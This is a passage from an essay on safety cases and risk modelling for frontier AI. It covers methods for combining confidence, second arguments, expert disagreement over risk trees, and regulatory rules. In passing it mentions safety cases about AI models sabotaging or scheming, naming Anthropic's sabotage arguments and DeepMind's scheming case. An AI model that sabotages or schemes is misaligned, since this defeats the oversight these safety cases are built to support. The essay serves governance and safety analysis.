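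In another counterexample, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the argument. If a technique averages the confidence in two claims, one held at 95% and the other at 50%, the result is 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger claim into ten, each held at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although the evidence hasn't changed. This resembles the car experiment, in which people gave a cause more weight after the researchers split its branch in two.

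People who work on safety cases seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have judged an argument to be logically sound. A reviewer with 0.01% confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, the result is 89.9% if the list is almost certainly complete and 0.009% if it almost certainly isn't. They call the example of splitting claims contrived because a smaller claim would normally have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence.

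Judging whether the argument is sound before calculating confidence answers the counterexample about the hazard list, but it helps less when competent reviewers disagree about whether the list is complete. One reviewer may judge the argument sound and calculate confidence, while another stops at the first stage. Graydon and Holloway also asked for experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby mainly offer derivations and worked examples.

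Bloomfield and Rushby have changed their own method too. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts as a general method, because both give very low confidence for any large argument, largely regardless of its structure. They now choose a formula based on how the claims are related. They still multiply confidences for the seven-day claim, because each stage depends on the one before. For claims about separate hazards, they take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In their example, three hazards make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the protection against them is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, while multiplying would give 68%.

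The average is the chance that the protection works against whichever hazard comes up, and the product is the chance that all three protections work, if they are independent. The average may be the right figure for random accidents. But an attacker who can find a broken protection will get through unless all three work, so a safety case about misuse should usually use the product, which is lower.

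### When a second argument helps

A developer can also increase confidence in a claim by supporting it with a second, separate argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare this to backing up one version of a program with a different version. The two versions should be more reliable together than either is alone, and two arguments might similarly be expected to give more confidence than one. They studied the idea with a Bayesian network in which one argument came from testing the software and the other from formal verification, a mathematical check of the program.

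In a similar example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

They then multiply 99.5%, the confidence if the two arguments are diverse and independent, by 90% confidence that they are, which gives 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right if the tests are as good as before. If the arguments aren't independent, a reviewer can still rely on the stronger one, testing, at 95%. Including that case gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

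A shared assumption lowers confidence much more. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But suppose half of the doubt about each argument comes from the same 5% chance that the developer's list of pathways is incomplete. The chance that both are wrong is then about 5.3%, and no number of further arguments based on that list could bring it below 5%. METR found this problem in three of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage, which all relied on one assessment of the model's aims.

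The most useful second argument is one that doesn't depend on the list. The firm in the three analysts' example could limit how much money can leave its accounts in a day. The limit would reduce losses from intrusion, fraud and any other way of making a false payment, including ways nobody has thought of. It relies on assumptions, such as that criminals can't raise the limit, and it doesn't prevent other losses, such as stolen trade secrets. But it can work even if the developer's tree is wrong.

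### Whether a safety case can replace a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that many people in AI safety treat a safety case as a full analysis of how harm could happen. Risk modelers try to describe each way harm could come about, while people building a safety case look for the smallest set of evidence that makes a credible argument for safety, so they can finish without exploring every pathway. They may also replace a claim they can't test with a similar one they can, and the result may no longer describe a real route to harm.

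Touzet and colleagues also draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who criticised safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A convincing argument can also stop people from looking for failures that nobody has examined. Leveson thought safety cases would work better if the people writing them tried to show that the system was unsafe.

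Supporters of safety cases have an answer to the point about bias. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for their own systems and propose that other people attack the argument, much as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer in court. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they weren't strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. The review of DeepMind's scheming case took the same approach.

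The dispute is partly about definitions. In the approach that Graydon and Holloway describe, which British regulators have used for decades, an organisation has to assess its hazards and choose controls, and the safety case records this work, with evidence that can include fault trees. On that definition, a safety case without a risk analysis behind it is a bad safety case. Touzet and colleagues also see safety cases and risk analysis as complementary. The two sides overlap, since Barrett co-wrote the paper with Touzet.

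Touzet and colleagues are right that a safety case can't replace a search for pathways to harm, as DeepMind's safety case shows. But a risk model doesn't guarantee a complete list of pathways either. SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, gave unlisted pathways a probability of zero in its cyber models. An advantage of a safety case in the style of Assurance 2.0 is that the developer has to claim explicitly that the list is complete, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

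### Three analysts and a 1% limit

Suppose a regulator will accept the firm's safety case only if the annual chance of a very large loss is below 1%. Analyst 1's estimate of 0.2% passes, while Analyst 2's 1.2% and Analyst 3's 2.6% fail. If the regulator pools the three results, the verdict depends on the method. The ordinary average of 1.3% fails, but the geometric mean of 0.85% passes. The tree with both the fraud pathway and the hidden factor gives 3.5%, which fails. Anyone who could choose the method after seeing the estimates could choose the verdict, so the regulator should set the method beforehand.

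The regulator could instead start with Analyst 1's safety case and work out how much doubt about it is acceptable. If the risk is 0.2% when Analyst 1 is right and 3.5% otherwise, the total risk reaches 1% when the probability that Analyst 1's tree is wrong is about 24%. Since two colleagues dispute the tree, it would be hard to argue for a lower probability than that.

Changing the firm may be easier than settling the argument. Suppose the firm requires a second person to approve large payments, and this stops half the frauds. Suppose it also tests the AI model the criminals use and finds that the model isn't very capable.

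| Tree | Now | With a second approver | With a second approver and a reassuring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion only, independent steps (Analyst 1) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Intrusion and fraud, independent steps (Analyst 2) | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Intrusion only, with the hidden factor (Analyst 3) | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.003% |
| Intrusion and fraud, with the hidden factor | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

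In the last column, all four trees pass. The analysts still disagree about the structure, but this no longer affects the decision. If the model had proved very capable in the test, the firm would have needed stronger protection against intrusion. The good result would hold only until criminals got a better model.

### Rules for deciding under disagreement

A regulator could require *every credible tree* to pass. Unlike averaging, this protects against a pathway only one expert has noticed, but it gives each expert a veto. If each of ten reviewers independently had a 10% chance of producing a convincing but mistaken tree that fails, at least one would do so 65% of the time. Developers would have a reason to consult as few experts as possible, or only those who agree with them. The regulator would have to choose the reviewers itself and exclude trees that aren't defensible, as seismologists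 do with their models.

Another option is to treat each *unresolved pathway as a defeater*. The developer then has to answer each specific objection by refuting it, blocking the pathway, or showing that the pathway adds very little risk, but doesn't have to satisfy every expert's whole tree. This takes time, and under Assurance 2.0 an unsettled objection stops the case just as a correct one does. A determined opponent could delay a system indefinitely by raising one implausible pathway after another.

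The regulator can limit this by first requiring more of the objector, who might have to name a starting condition, describe each step to the harm and give some reason to think each step is possible. Analyst 2 could easily do this for fraud, since employees have been deceived before. Someone who worried that criminals might guess a long random password could also describe the steps, but the firm could dismiss the objection by counting the possible passwords. A strict standard of evidence would also exclude real pathways to harm that have never occurred, so it would be safer to ask for a coherent account of the steps than for a past example.

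A regulator could also demand more confidence when the potential harm is more severe. Other industries already do something like this. For example, the standard for aircraft software has five levels, which require more work from the developer as the danger from a failure increases. Barrett and colleagues agree that more dangerous AI systems need more confidence, but note that no such standard exists for frontier AI.

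Under the formula for an unsound argument, a lower risk limit requires more confidence in the argument. If the risk is 1% when the argument is wrong and negligible otherwise, a limit of 0.1% allows up to a 10% chance that the argument is wrong. For a much worse harm with a limit of 0.001%, that chance could be at most 0.1%. An argument with seven independent claims that must all be true would then need about 99.99% confidence in each.

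Nobody can honestly claim that much confidence in a forecast of how a company's managers will behave in an emergency. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby advise using numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems. The rule would therefore require the most exact numbers where they are least reliable, and developers might invent them. A regulator could avoid this by asking for more layers of protection and more outside challenge as severity rises, instead of a percentage.

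Treating pathways as defeaters seems the most workable of these rules for structural disagreement, provided that objectors have to be specific and someone other than the developer decides which objections are credible. It lets people settle a dispute by blocking a pathway, even if they never agree how likely it was. It doesn't cover pathways that no expert has raised, so the regulator would also need to include in the final estimate some doubt that every pathway has been identified.

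### What current rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to model systemic risks as well as estimate them. According to Jackson and colleagues, this part of the Code applies to providers of the most advanced models and calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. They say the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law, also call for developers of frontier AI to assess systemic risks but largely leave the method open.

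This allows a lot of structural disagreement. If two developers modelled the same risk, one with Analyst 1's tree and the other with Analyst 2's, both could say they had done risk modelling. A regulator objecting to the shorter tree would first have to argue that the state of the art includes a particular way of searching for pathways or comparing them with other experts' lists.

Who should check the models is also an open question for AI governance, according to Touzet and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway report that British safety-case rules in other industries compel operators to commission independent audits of their safety management and to revisit their assessments as technology changes. For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to model scenarios and the dependencies between them, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results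 with limits set in advance. Regulators would also have to decide beforehand what to do if the developer's tree meets those limits but the auditors' tree does not.
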